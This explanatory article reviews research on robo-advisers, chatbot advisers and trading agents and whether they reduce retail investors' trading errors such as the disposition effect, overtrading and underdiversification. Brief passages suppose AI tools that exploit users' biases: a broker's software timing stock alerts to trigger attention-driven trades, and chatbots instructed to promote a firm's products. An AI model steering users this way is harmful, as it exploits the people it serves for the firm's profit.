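# Whether AI investment advisers correct or exploit retail investors' behavioral biases

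## Retail trading errors and the kinds of AI adviser

An AI investment adviser is a computer system that helps people decide how to invest their money, or invests it for them. Some build a portfolio from a questionnaire, others answer questions in conversation, and a newer kind can place orders in a brokerage account. Many users are retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own money.

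Economists have studied retail investors' accounts for decades and keep finding the same mistakes in different countries. A trading error is a choice that predictably leaves an investor worse off by the investor's own goals, such as paying more for the same fund, though it can be hard to tell an error from an unusual preference. These errors stem from behavioral biases, which are habits of judgment that push many people in the same direction.

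Because the errors are predictable, a company that holds a customer's trading history can often guess the next one and use the guess to discourage or encourage it. If a customer tends to buy whatever stock was in the news that morning, the company's software could show a warning before the order goes through, or suggest a broad fund instead. It could also send an alert about another stock in the news at the hour when the customer usually trades. Both versions need the same data and much the same model. Which one the company builds depends on its goals, and a broker that earns money from each order has a reason to build the alert. Knowing how well the software spots a bias is therefore not enough to tell whether it corrects or exploits that bias.

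### The main errors and their costs

The disposition effect, named by Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman in 1985, is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Terrance Odean measured it in 1998, using trading records from a US discount broker for 1987 to 1993, and found that customers sold their winners at a much higher rate than their losers. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Ignatius, 1999), a digest of Odean's paper, reports that a wish to rebalance portfolios by trimming holdings that had grown did not seem to explain the pattern. The stocks' later performance did not justify keeping losers in the hope of a recovery either. Over the following year, the winners that customers had sold beat the losers they had kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Selling a winner in a taxable account also brings a tax bill, while selling a loser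 would have reduced one. December was the one exception, because many customers then sold losers to cut their taxes.

Overtrading means trading so often that it lowers the investor's return. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year. The average household, which turned over 75% of its portfolio annually, earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%, or 6.5 percentage points less than the market. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $26,900 at the market's rate and to about $19,100 at the rate of the most active households. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain this, because people who overrate their own judgment see more trades worth making. But Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, argue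 that a household can trade often for rational reasons. A comparison between groups can't rule that out on its own, since people who trade a lot may differ from the rest in other ways.

Holding too few different investments is costly because it exposes investors to risk that, in standard financial theory, earns no reward. Under that theory, investors are rewarded for bearing the risk that the whole market falls, but not the risk that something goes wrong at one company, and someone who owns three stocks bears a lot of the second kind. In *The Aggregate Cost of Equity Underdiversification*, Jesper Rangvid and colleagues examined the share portfolios, outside retirement savings, of every retail investor in Denmark. They calculated that investors could add up to three percentage points a year to their expected return, with no extra risk, by diversifying concentrated portfolios. In the United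 States, Goetzmann and Kumar (2008), in *Equity Portfolio Diversification*, found that the problem was worst among younger, poorer and less educated investors, and that small accounts and trading costs did little to explain it. A few investors seemed to concentrate their money because they had better information, but for most, concentration was costly.

Three points a year is the top of the Danish range, and a typical household may lose much less. In *Down or Out*, Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007) used Swedish wealth-tax records covering all of the country's roughly 4.8 million households from 1999 to 2002, and they counted funds and cash as well as individual stocks. They measured each household's return loss, the gap between its portfolio's expected return and the highest return available at the same risk. The median loss was small, largely because so many people held mutual funds diversified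 across companies and countries, but the loss at the 95th percentile was large. Households that stayed out of the stock market also gave up returns, though Calvet and colleagues cut their estimate of that cost by almost half when they assumed these households would invest badly if they entered. An adviser that brought them in with a sensible portfolio could in principle recover the larger estimated loss.

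Investors who chase past returns move money into whatever has recently done well, and they tend to do so late. Geoffrey Friesen and Travis Sapp (2007), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Investor Returns*, compared the returns of US stock funds with what the funds' investors earned, given when they bought and sold. From 1991 to 2004, bad timing lowered investors' returns by 1.56 percentage points a year.

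People also buy what catches their attention. Nobody can weigh thousands of stocks, so a buyer picks from the few that come to mind, often those in the news or at the top of a list. In *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied customers of Robinhood, a US brokerage app. The stocks these customers bought most heavily on a given day returned an average of 4.7 percentage points less over 20 days than a benchmark would predict. This figure covers only each day's most popular purchases, so it overstates what customers lost on their whole portfolios. When the app went down, trading fell most in the stocks that were getting the most attention. Robinhood attracts inexperienced investors, which explains some of this attention-driven buying, but Barber and colleagues trace part of it to features of the app.

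The plainest error is paying a higher fee for the same exposure. An index fund copies a published list of stocks, so two funds that track the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies, hold nearly the same stocks, and the one with the higher fee will almost always return less. In *Are Investors Rational?*, Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Jeffrey Busse (2004) found that returns on S&P 500 funds differed by more than two percentage points a year, and that investors responded to these easily predicted differences less than rational buyers would. An expensive index fund is close to a dominated product, one that returns less than an available alternative whatever the market does.

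The disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers, can lead to other errors. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) studied customers of a Dutch bank and people in experiments. Their results suggest that investors judge their own skill more by the gains and losses they have realized than by how their whole portfolio has done, so selling winners and keeping losers gives them a flattering record. Investors who did this were overconfident about their ability, and in the experiments they went on to take more risk. If that holds generally, an adviser that reduced the disposition effect might also reduce some other errors.

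### Measuring the disposition effect

To find out whether an adviser reduces the disposition effect, researchers need a number for it. The standard measure compares two proportions, which Barber, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Aggregate Investor Reluctant to Realise Losses?*, write like this:

Proportion of gains realized = realized gains ÷ (realized gains + paper gains)

Proportion of losses realized = realized losses ÷ (realized losses + paper losses)

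A realized gain is a stock that the investor sold for more than its average purchase price. A paper gain is a stock that the investor still holds and that trades above that price. Losses are defined the same way for stocks below that price. The researchers count an unsold stock as neither a gain nor a loss if its average purchase price lies between its high and low for the day. The disposition effect is the proportion of gains realized minus the proportion of losses realized.

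Suppose an investor sells 5 of 20 winners and 2 of 20 losers. The proportion of gains realized is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, the proportion of losses realized is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, and the score is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The score is zero if the investor sells winners and losers at the same rate, and negative if they sell losers at a higher rate.

The score depends on how many stocks a person owns. If the investor in the example held twice as many stocks, 40 winners and 40 losers, but still sold 5 and 2, the score would drop to 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, while the ratio of the two proportions would stay at 2.5. An AI adviser that spreads a client's money over more stocks could therefore lower the score without changing how the client feels about losses, so a careful study would report both the score and the ratio.

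Barber and colleagues calculated the two proportions using every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1995 to 1999, more than a billion trades by nearly four million traders. In aggregate, investors were about twice as likely to sell a stock if it was showing a gain rather than a loss, and 84% of them sold winners faster than losers. Taiwan did not tax capital gains, so taxes can't have distorted the result. Men and women showed the bias to a similar degree. Domestic mutual funds and foreign investors did not show it, but corporations and professional dealers did.

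Researchers disagree about the cause. The usual explanation draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, here the price they paid, and a person who is behind may prefer to gamble on getting even. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, reasoned that if investors simply disliked booking a loss, the chance of a sale should jump as a stock moves from just below its purchase price to just above it. They found little evidence of a jump. The chance of selling was V-shaped, rising with the size of the gain or loss, and investors who had held a stock only briefly were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one.

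The dispute over why people hold losing stocks matters for the design of an adviser. If selling feels like admitting a mistake, software could help by selling on a schedule or by showing the portfolio as a whole. If people expect a rebound, the adviser would have to change their belief about the stock.

### Robo-advisers, chatbot advisers and trading agents

Three kinds of system go by the name of AI adviser, and they leave the customer with very different amounts of control.

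| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser | Answers to a questionnaire, typically about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk | A portfolio, which the service often trades and rebalances | The client decides to sign up and pay in; fixed rules then pick the trades |
| Chatbot adviser | Questions in ordinary language, sometimes with documents attached | An answer in words | The user, for every trade |
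| Trading agent | Instructions, and access to a brokerage account | Orders to buy and sell | The user, if the agent needs approval for each order; otherwise the agent, within the access it has |

A robo-adviser uses fixed rules to turn questionnaire answers into a portfolio. After the client invests, those rules need not depend on the day's news or the client's regret over a bad purchase. The client's biases can still affect the portfolio if they influence the questionnaire answers (people may report more appetite for risk after a good year) or lead the client to override or leave the service.

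A chatbot adviser runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. It may be a general-purpose product, such as ChatGPT or Google Gemini, or part of a broker's own app. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) classified more than 40,000 questions that investors asked Alpha, a chatbot from the US brokerage Public. Most often, investors wanted help understanding financial information, such as the health of a company's profit margins or the performance of its battery business. They also often asked for lists of stocks that met some condition, such as recent market movements. Such questions don't reveal what the investor already owns or paid for it, so a chatbot that receives only the question could explain the battery business well but miss that the investor's savings are all in that company.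 The user also places the trade, so good advice helps only if the user follows it.

A trading agent can place orders itself. It could hold a user to a plan they would otherwise abandon in a bad week. It could also carry out a bad idea faster and more often than a person using an app, and the user may not check until later. Much depends on whether the user must approve each order, because approval lets them catch the software's mistakes but also reintroduce their own.

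### How many investors use AI

Published estimates run from 14% to 78%, and most of the spread probably comes from how each survey was put together.

A low estimate comes from YouGov, which surveyed 2,420 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 854 were do-it-yourself investors, meaning they held investments and had no current financial adviser. In that group, 14% used AI tools, agents or chatbots to learn about investment products or strategies, including 25% of Generation Z and 4% of Baby Boomers, and 9% had some of their money with a robo-adviser. In the same month, International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reported on a study by the asset manager Fidelity International, in which 23% of UK retail investors used generative AI such as ChatGPT to support their investment decisions, including 36% of those aged 18 to 34 and 5% of those over 55.

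The 78% figure comes from a BridgeWise survey of 2,100 people in 19 countries, reported in InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026). BridgeWise sells AI for wealth management, so it benefits if people think its use is already widespread. The sample also combines regions where use is high, notably the Middle East and Latin America, with North America and Europe, where it is lower. The survey's wording was also loose, since "AI tools" that "support investment-related decisions" could cover almost anything.

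Estimates of how many investors use AI depend heavily on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Blankespoor and colleagues surveyed 2,175 investors in 2024 and found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. But 41% of those users did so rarely and only 32% did so weekly or more, so weekly users were about 15% of the whole sample. Even that may overstate use among typical investors at the time. Roughly half of the respondents came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest were customers of Public, who had a chatbot in their brokerage app. The researchers warn that these respondents may be more open to AI than the typical investor.

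A fair guess is that between one in seven and one in four ordinary investors in the United States and Britain use AI for investing in 2026, with much higher use among the young. None of these surveys gives a separate count of people who let an agent trade for them. YouGov's question mentions agents but is about learning, so a person who has given an agent control of a brokerage account might well answer no.

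YouGov also found that 54% of do-it-yourself investors who used AI for information were very or extremely confident in managing their own investments, compared with 35% of all the do-it-yourself investors surveyed. AI may have raised their confidence, or confident people may be quicker to try it, but the survey can't show which.

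## How robo-advisers change trading errors

A robo-adviser can reduce trading errors by making decisions for the client. How much this helps depends on how good its rules are and whether the client overrides them. Economists have measured both in several countries, but mostly with data from 2014 to 2022, so their results describe older systems than those available in 2026.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

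*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes the steps that most robo-advisers follow. An algorithm uses the client's questionnaire answers to assign a risk category. Each category has a model portfolio, usually built from exchange-traded funds, which trade on a stock exchange like shares. The software then rebalances the portfolio, buying and selling to bring it back to its planned mix.

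The theory behind the model portfolios is mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It weighs the return an investor can expect against variance, the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns swing around their average. In the simplest case the client divides their money between a stock fund and a safe asset. Each extra dollar in stocks adds the same amount of expected return, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of the share in stocks. At some point another dollar in stocks is no longer worth the risk, and that point is:

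Share in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn than the safe asset, and risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes risk. If the excess return is 5% a year, volatility is 18% and risk aversion is 3, the variance is 0.18² = 0.0324 and the share in stocks is 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. A risk aversion of 2 would give 77%, and 6 would give 26%.

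Nobody knows these inputs precisely, and small changes in them can shift the recommended stock share a lot. If the excess return is 4% rather than 5%, the share falls from 51% to 41%. But a moderate error in the share does little harm. In this model, the yearly loss from holding the wrong share is ½ × risk aversion × variance × (the gap)². For a client who should hold 51% in stocks, being ten percentage points off is equivalent to losing about 0.05% a year. Holding no stocks is equivalent to losing 1.3%, and holding only stocks 1.1%. A rough risk score can therefore provide most of the benefit.

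Different steps in robo-advising correct different errors. The risk score can move people who hold only cash into the market and limit the stock holdings of people who would otherwise put everything in stocks. The model portfolio corrects underdiversification by spreading money across many companies, and it also reduces high fees if its funds are cheap. It doesn't let investors add whatever stock was in the news that morning.

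Rebalancing takes over the decision to sell. If stocks gain 30% while the safe asset earns nothing, the client's 51% grows to about 57.5%, and the software sells stocks until the share is back at 51%. It ignores what the client paid, so a reluctance to book losses can't affect the trade, and neither can excitement about a recent winner. (Rebalancing does tend to sell what has gone up, so an account on autopilot can still show a disposition effect on the standard measure. A researcher would have to separate those sales from the client's own.)

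The questionnaire is the weak part of robo-advice. In audits of US and European platforms from about 2018 to 2020, reviewed by Gamba and colleagues, some questions had no visible effect on the risk category. Platforms that gave a client the same risk label could recommend substantially different portfolios. By the loss formula above, a 30-percentage-point gap in the share of stocks would cost the example client about 0.4% a year, more than many index funds charge. Some platforms also earn money from in-house funds and clients' idle cash, which can influence what they recommend.

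### Which investors gain

The best-known field study found opposite effects on different clients. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) examined Portfolio Optimizer, a tool that an Indian brokerage gave its clients in July 2015, and followed their trading until early 2017. Unlike the standard robo-adviser, the tool dealt only in individual stocks and required the client to approve the trades. It loaded the client's holdings and added as many as 15 heavily traded stocks that the brokerage chose. It then used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio (expected excess return divided by volatility). The client could place all the orders with one click.

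Clients who had held one or two stocks before using the tool gained the most. On average, they roughly doubled the number of stocks they owned, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten stocks cut the number slightly and traded more, and their returns did not improve. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%. The increase came from clients who were already diversified, for whom the tool may have been mainly a new reason to trade.

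These comparisons are between each client's behavior before and after they first used the tool. That rules out fixed differences between people, such as intelligence or wealth, but a client may have tried the tool because they had just decided to change how they invested. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used the brokerage's phone records from days when it asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who were called the same day but did not answer.

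Most results held up in this comparison, but the fall in volatility disappeared. Investors who held few stocks still diversified, and those who held many still cut back. Some self-selection remains. Although missing a call is mostly luck, investors who answered chose whether to use the tool during the call, and the group that used it excludes those who declined.

All groups showed less bias after using the tool. On the standard measure, the disposition effect fell from about 2 percentage points to about 1.4, a drop of roughly 30%. The tendency to sell the best performer in the portfolio fell by about 26%. The researchers measured trend chasing by counting the days on which a stock rose in the five trading days before a client bought it. This fell by only about 1%, but clients had shown little trend chasing to begin with. Before using the tool, they bought stocks that had risen on an average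 of 2.45 of the five days, about what chance would give. The researchers point out that the tool could even have increased trend chasing over a longer span, because an optimizer that learns from three years of prices tends to favor stocks that rose during those years.

Part of the fall in bias may also be mechanical. An optimizer's orders don't favor holding on to losers, so an investor who places them will look less biased without having learned anything. The median user used the tool once. D'Acunto and colleagues report that the disposition effect fell for almost 85% of the clients who had shown it most strongly and for about 60% of those who had shown it least. But people with extreme scores in one period tend to have less extreme scores in the next even without any intervention, so this pattern is weak evidence that the tool helps the most biased people most.

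A German study, *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024), covers something closer to the standard product, a robo-adviser that an online bank launched in 2014. It uses data up to October 2017. Among existing clients who joined, the share of index funds rose by 20.6 percentage points from an average of 11.6%. The share of their stock investments in German companies and funds fell by 10.1 points from 35.4%, and the share of risky assets rose by 9.5 points from 44.6%. The last change is harder to judge, because more risk helps people who held too little and hurts people who already held enough.

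Turnover also rose by about a third, all of it from buying, even though Loos and colleagues left out the two months after clients joined. The average portfolio grew from about €42,000 to €74,000, so some of the extra buying may have been clients investing new money, but any trading costs would still reduce the benefit.

Researchers could also check for self-selection at the German bank, because it advertised the service to clients at randomly chosen times. If people joined because they had already decided to invest differently, those who joined without an advertisement should have changed the most. Instead, the changes were larger among clients who joined after the bank had contacted them. This doesn't rule out self-selection, but it is evidence against the idea that the robo-adviser merely attracted people who were about to improve anyway.

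### Whether users learn to manage their own accounts better

Many clients give a robo-adviser only part of their money and keep trading with the rest. If they learn from the service, they should also trade better in the accounts they run themselves. Hao, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Performance* with BangNiTou, a robo-adviser that Vanguard and the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2020 inside the payment app Alipay. It accepts clients with as little as about $140 and trades for them without asking for approval. The researchers, one of whom works at Ant Group, had records from July 2019 to March 2021 for 74,090 people who joined in the second half of 2020 and for similar Alipay users who did not.

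After joining a robo-adviser, people diversified the accounts they still managed themselves. Their portfolio concentration, measured by adding up the squared share of each fund, fell by about 0.05 compared with non-joiners, equivalent to going from four equal holdings to five. They also became less prone to trading funds one at a time without considering the whole portfolio. Their tendencies to buy attention-grabbing funds, recent winners and funds with lottery-like returns fell only slightly, by between 2% and 6% of the standard deviation across investors. Hao and colleagues did not test the disposition effect.

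People who joined were already more diversified and less biased on most measures, so a plain comparison with other Alipay users would overstate the service's effect. The researchers therefore matched each joiner with a non-joiner who had invested in much the same way, and compared how each person changed over time. This method doesn't account for people who happened to be learning about investing when they joined and might have improved without the service.

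To address that problem, they used pop-up advertisements that Alipay showed to randomly chosen users from October to December 2020. Of those who saw one, 8.1% joined, compared with 3.5% of those who did not. Because the users were chosen at random, prior interest can't explain any later difference in how well the two groups invested on average. Dividing that difference by the difference in joining rates gives an estimate of the effect of joining. By this estimate, joining still improved five of the six measures of bias, all except the tendency to buy attention-grabbing funds.

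This test is better than matching alone, but it relies on the advertisement changing behavior only by getting people to join. In the matched sample that Hao and colleagues report in detail, 52% of people who saw the advertisement joined, compared with 46% of those who did not see it. The method divides any difference in behavior between the two groups by that six-point gap, which multiplies the difference by about 16. If the advertisement made people think about diversification and so changed their behavior even slightly, the resulting error in the robo-adviser's estimated effect would be many times larger. The estimates were three to four times the size of the simpler ones. Perhaps people who needed an advertisement to join had more to learn, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

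The service also seems unlikely to have taught users much. The median user gave it 2.4% of their money in Alipay. The average user opened it about 17 times a month but spent only 160 seconds there in total, or less than ten seconds a visit. Heavier users improved more, which is consistent with learning, though keen people may both read more and improve more. At the German bank, Loos and colleagues found that clients' self-managed holdings mostly changed in the same direction as their whole portfolios, but much less, and the home bias in those holdings got worse. Self-selection probably doesn't explain all of the Chinese result on diversification, but the evidence that robo-advisers cure people of biased fund choices is weak.

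### How human advisers compare

A robo-adviser can be useful if it improves on the client's alternative, which for some clients is a human adviser. *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias* (Andries, Bonelli and Sraer, 2024) studies 7,494 clients of Portzamparc, a French brokerage for affluent investors, from 2016 to 2021. Until January 2018, the advisers' screens showed what each client had paid for each stock and highlighted which holdings were up or down. The firm then removed this information from the advisers' screens, but clients could still see it on their own.

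Removing purchase prices weakened the disposition effect among clients who spoke with their adviser every week or two. Before the change, these clients were about 1.5 times as likely to sell a stock at a gain as at a loss. Afterward the ratio was about 1.1, well below the ratio for clients who rarely spoke with their advisers. The advisers had apparently been passing the bias on or reinforcing it, since removing the prices should have made the bias worse if advisers had been using them to talk clients out of it. The firm gave advisers a new indicator of stocks' recent momentum at the same time, but Andries and colleagues found that it did not explain the change in selling.

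The clients' returns rose by about 0.2 percentage points a month compared with the less-advised group. Once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of stock the clients held, notably recent winners, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Selling losers more readily leaves an investor with more stocks that have recently risen, which raised returns in those years but might not in others.

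A robo-adviser that rebalances without using purchase prices already includes this fix. Some US services do use purchase prices, but they do so for tax-loss harvesting, which is selling losing investments to reduce the client's tax bill. This works against the disposition effect. The French result also suggests that a brokerage could reduce the bias cheaply by changing what its software displays, without offering automated advice.

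Human advisers may do better at diversification. When clients of the German bank switched to its robo-adviser, those who had managed their own money raised their share of index funds by 21.2 percentage points and those who had used a human adviser by 4.7, according to Loos and colleagues. Similarly, portfolio concentration fell more among clients who had managed their own money. One explanation is that the human advisers had already fixed some of the worst portfolios. But human-advised clients may have added less to index funds because they kept the expensive funds their advisers had chosen.

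### Getting people to take the advice

Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection because researchers decide who gets advice. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023), people traded over several rounds for real money. Some could get advice from a robo-adviser that aimed for the highest expected profit given what they held. Access to this advice lowered the disposition effect, mainly because people became more willing to sell losers. They may find it easier to admit a mistake when an adviser recommends the sale.

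In another experiment, Back and colleagues changed how the adviser looked and kept the advice the same. The human-like version had a name and answered questions typed in ordinary language, while the plain version had a button that displayed the recommendation. People with the human-like version showed a larger disposition effect because they asked for advice less often. When the software sent the advice without waiting for a request, the difference disappeared. The researchers suggest that asking a human-like adviser for help can make people feel dependent or incompetent.

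Back and colleagues ran these experiments before people routinely asked chatbots questions, so the reluctance to ask may have faded. The finding about sending advice automatically is less tied to that period, because a client who holds on to losing investments may never ask whether to sell them, and an adviser that waits to be asked won't help.

People may also turn help down after trying it. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, ran a three-week artificial stock market with three chances to trade each day. Participants spent one week trading alone and one with an algorithm, then chose between the two for the final week. Some got an algorithm that bought or sold according to the odds that a stock would rise, and others got one that only stopped them from trading. Only some participants could override the algorithm's decisions.

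Every version of the algorithm lowered the disposition effect, including the one that only blocked trades. Yet most participants chose to trade alone in the final week. Participants were more willing to accept an algorithm they could override, and they preferred the one that traded actively. Among people who had just spent a week trading alone, those with a stronger disposition effect, who needed help more, were less likely to accept it, though this effect was small. Success mattered more, and people who had done well alone mostly kept trading alone.

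Good advice is also hard to recognize in a noisy market. The best algorithm in this experiment made the right call only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Over 20 independent calls, an adviser with that accuracy has about a 41% chance of getting ten or fewer right. A client who judges an adviser on a few weeks of results could easily drop a good one or keep a bad one that got lucky.

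Others follow only part of the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed each of 400 South Korean workers one of two pension portfolios written by general-purpose language models. The two groups' final choices differed by about 37% as much as the portfolios did.

### Defaults and overrides

A robo-adviser can set the default, which is what happens if the client does nothing. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) provides the most direct test, a ten-week investment experiment run in 2022 with 742 people from Britain. Each started with £50 of experimental money, and 100 participants chosen at random received the final value of their portfolio. One group invested alone, another received weekly advice that matched their taste for risk, and for the rest the software carried out the same advice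 unless they overrode it.

| Group | Entirely in cash in week 10 | Visited the platform in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 38.7% | 35.9% |
| Advice only | 25.2% | 42.4% |
| Advice carried out unless overridden | 0.4% | 55.8% |

Both kinds of advice helped people rebalance and hedge, but automatic investing helped significantly more than advice alone. About two-thirds of the people who visited their automatic accounts only checked or confirmed the portfolio, and the rest changed it. On a £50 stake, the benefit of automatic investing over no advice was equivalent to a guaranteed payment of almost £7.50.

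That gain is too large to expect from a real service. Cash in the experiment lost 10% every week, so leaving money uninvested was extremely expensive. Everyone without automatic investing also started in cash, so part of the gap in the table reflects only their starting position. And the advice was optimal because the researchers knew the true odds of every investment, which no real robo-adviser does.

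Lambrecht and colleagues also tested whether advice keeps people out of a dominated product, one that pays less than an available alternative in every outcome. In the last four weeks they offered an investment that turned £100 into £120, £120 or £36 in three equally likely outcomes. A mix of 40% cash and 30% in each of the two other investments turned £100 into £123, £123 or £42, but few people would notice this without doing the arithmetic. Both groups with advice put significantly less money into the bad investment, and automatic investing did no better than advice alone. A warning may be enough to stop people from buying a bad product, though a default helps more when their mistake is to do nothing.

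Clients outside the laboratory also tend to stick with defaults. Gamba and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bräuer in which investors who had previously held only stocks stayed at a robo-adviser's preset 50% in stocks. First-time users were the least likely to change it. For the client in the earlier example, whose ideal share is 51%, that default is nearly perfect. For someone half as averse to risk, the same formula gives an ideal share of about 103%, and staying at 50% is equivalent to losing about 0.7% a year. Someone twice as averse to risk should hold 26%, and staying at 50% is equivalent to losing about 0.6% a year. Investors may accept the preset share because they had been holding too much in stocks or because they just didn't touch the slider, and their behavior looks the same in either case.

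Full automation may not be necessary if reminders arrive at the right time. Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser for French employee savings plans that alerts investors when their portfolio drifts too far from its target and leaves the decision to them. People who used it stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. Bianchi and Brière calculated that automatic rebalancing would have earned them only slightly more. These investors had chosen to sign up, so they were probably more willing than most to act on an alert. The trading experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti also suggests that some people would not use a robo-adviser if they couldn't reject its advice.

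## The quality and biases of language-model advice

A robo-adviser recommends the same portfolio to everyone who gives the same questionnaire answers. A chatbot adviser writes a new answer each time, which depends on the language model behind it and on how the user words the question. A company could also instruct its chatbot to promote certain products, but the researchers discussed here tested models without such instructions, so their results measure the baseline quality of the advice before a firm's interests affect it.

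### Simulating a lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for their whole adult lives. They first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. They kept the messages of 952 people. The messages were short and often vague. Descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. A typical user might ask where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterward, according to Vereckey's MIT article about the research, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

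The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to as late as 89. For each year, their program picked a message by a real person of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its numbers with the simulated person's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets such as crypto and gold. The program drew the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, in line with US data, and repeated the process with the new balances.

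One simulated 26-year-old had $24,380 saved and earned $62,223 a year after tax. The program used a message from a 25-year-old who found it hard to spend money and wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15–25% of pay, low-cost index funds and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into a split of the income: $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for diversified stock funds.

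The benchmark was life-cycle theory, which assumes that people want a steady standard of living even though their income changes. Under the theory, they save while they work, spend the savings in retirement and keep a reserve in case they lose their job. They also put a smaller share of their savings in stocks as they get older, because future wages act somewhat like a safe asset and older workers have fewer years of wages ahead.

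By this standard, following GPT-5.2's advice would improve most people's finances. A third of the people surveyed owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone came to own stocks, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The share of wealth in stocks was as much as 40 percentage points higher than in the survey, and it fell after about age 45. Nearly all of this money was in diversified funds. Many simulated people held individual stocks, crypto or gold by retirement, but these averaged only 2–3% of their holders' wealth.

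The large gains come from following the advice every year from age 22. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share of wealth in stocks by about 5 points. Real users would also follow only part of the advice, as the South Korean workers studied by Choi and colleagues did.

The advice would therefore reduce two costly errors, staying out of the stock market and holding too few investments. The simulation can't show whether it would reduce the disposition effect, because the program doesn't track what people paid for their holdings.

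### Rules of thumb and better questions

GPT-5.2 did worse when good advice depended on a person's circumstances. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were exact multiples of 10%. More than 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in keeping with a popular rule of thumb. Almost nobody following life-cycle theory would withdraw so little. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 told them to cut spending by about as much, even if they had savings, which are meant for this situation. In the benchmark, spending barely fell.

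Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much the advice favored saving by calculating what preferences would make it the best plan. It would be best for someone with a discount factor of 1.034, meaning a person who gives spending next year 3.4% more weight than spending today. Discount factors are usually a little below one. The researchers suggest that such advice could still help if people tend to save less than an adviser tells them to.

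GPT-5.2 also did almost no rebalancing. If a market fall cut an investor's share in stocks from 60% to 55%, a robo-adviser would restore it to 60%, but GPT-5.2's advice typically left it near 55% because the advice mostly concerned where to put new savings. An investor who asked for help could therefore keep earlier bad investments and add an index fund to them.

The researchers next tried a more expert question, which they call the academic prompt. It listed the person's age, income, balances and job history and stated assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security. It also told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in portfolio theory and life-cycle planning. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report these differences:

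| GPT-5.2's advice | Ordinary messages | Academic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that were exact multiples of 10% | 30.7% | 14.6% |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% of savings or less | 98.1% | 8.8% |
| Change in stock share per point of market drift (0 = full rebalancing) | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The academic prompt also brought the discount factor down to 0.99, and spending fell less after a job loss. It did nothing for rebalancing.

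Missing facts explain only part of the improvement. Adding the person's full financial details to the ordinary messages and asking for numbers directly lowered the share of withdrawals at or below 4% only from 98.3% to 92.4%. Most of the change must have come from the stated assumptions and the instructions about how to plan. A company could build those into its chatbot so that customers wouldn't have to supply them.

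GPT-5.2's advice also varied when the question stayed the same. Across five answers to each person's question, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. For a client with a risk aversion of 3, an error of that size is equivalent to losing about 0.02% a year, so it matters much less than whether the client invests at all.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice, including the rules of thumb and the lack of rebalancing, so these faults are not unique to GPT-5.2. However, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, and a model that spends longer on each answer might do better.

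### Who gains least

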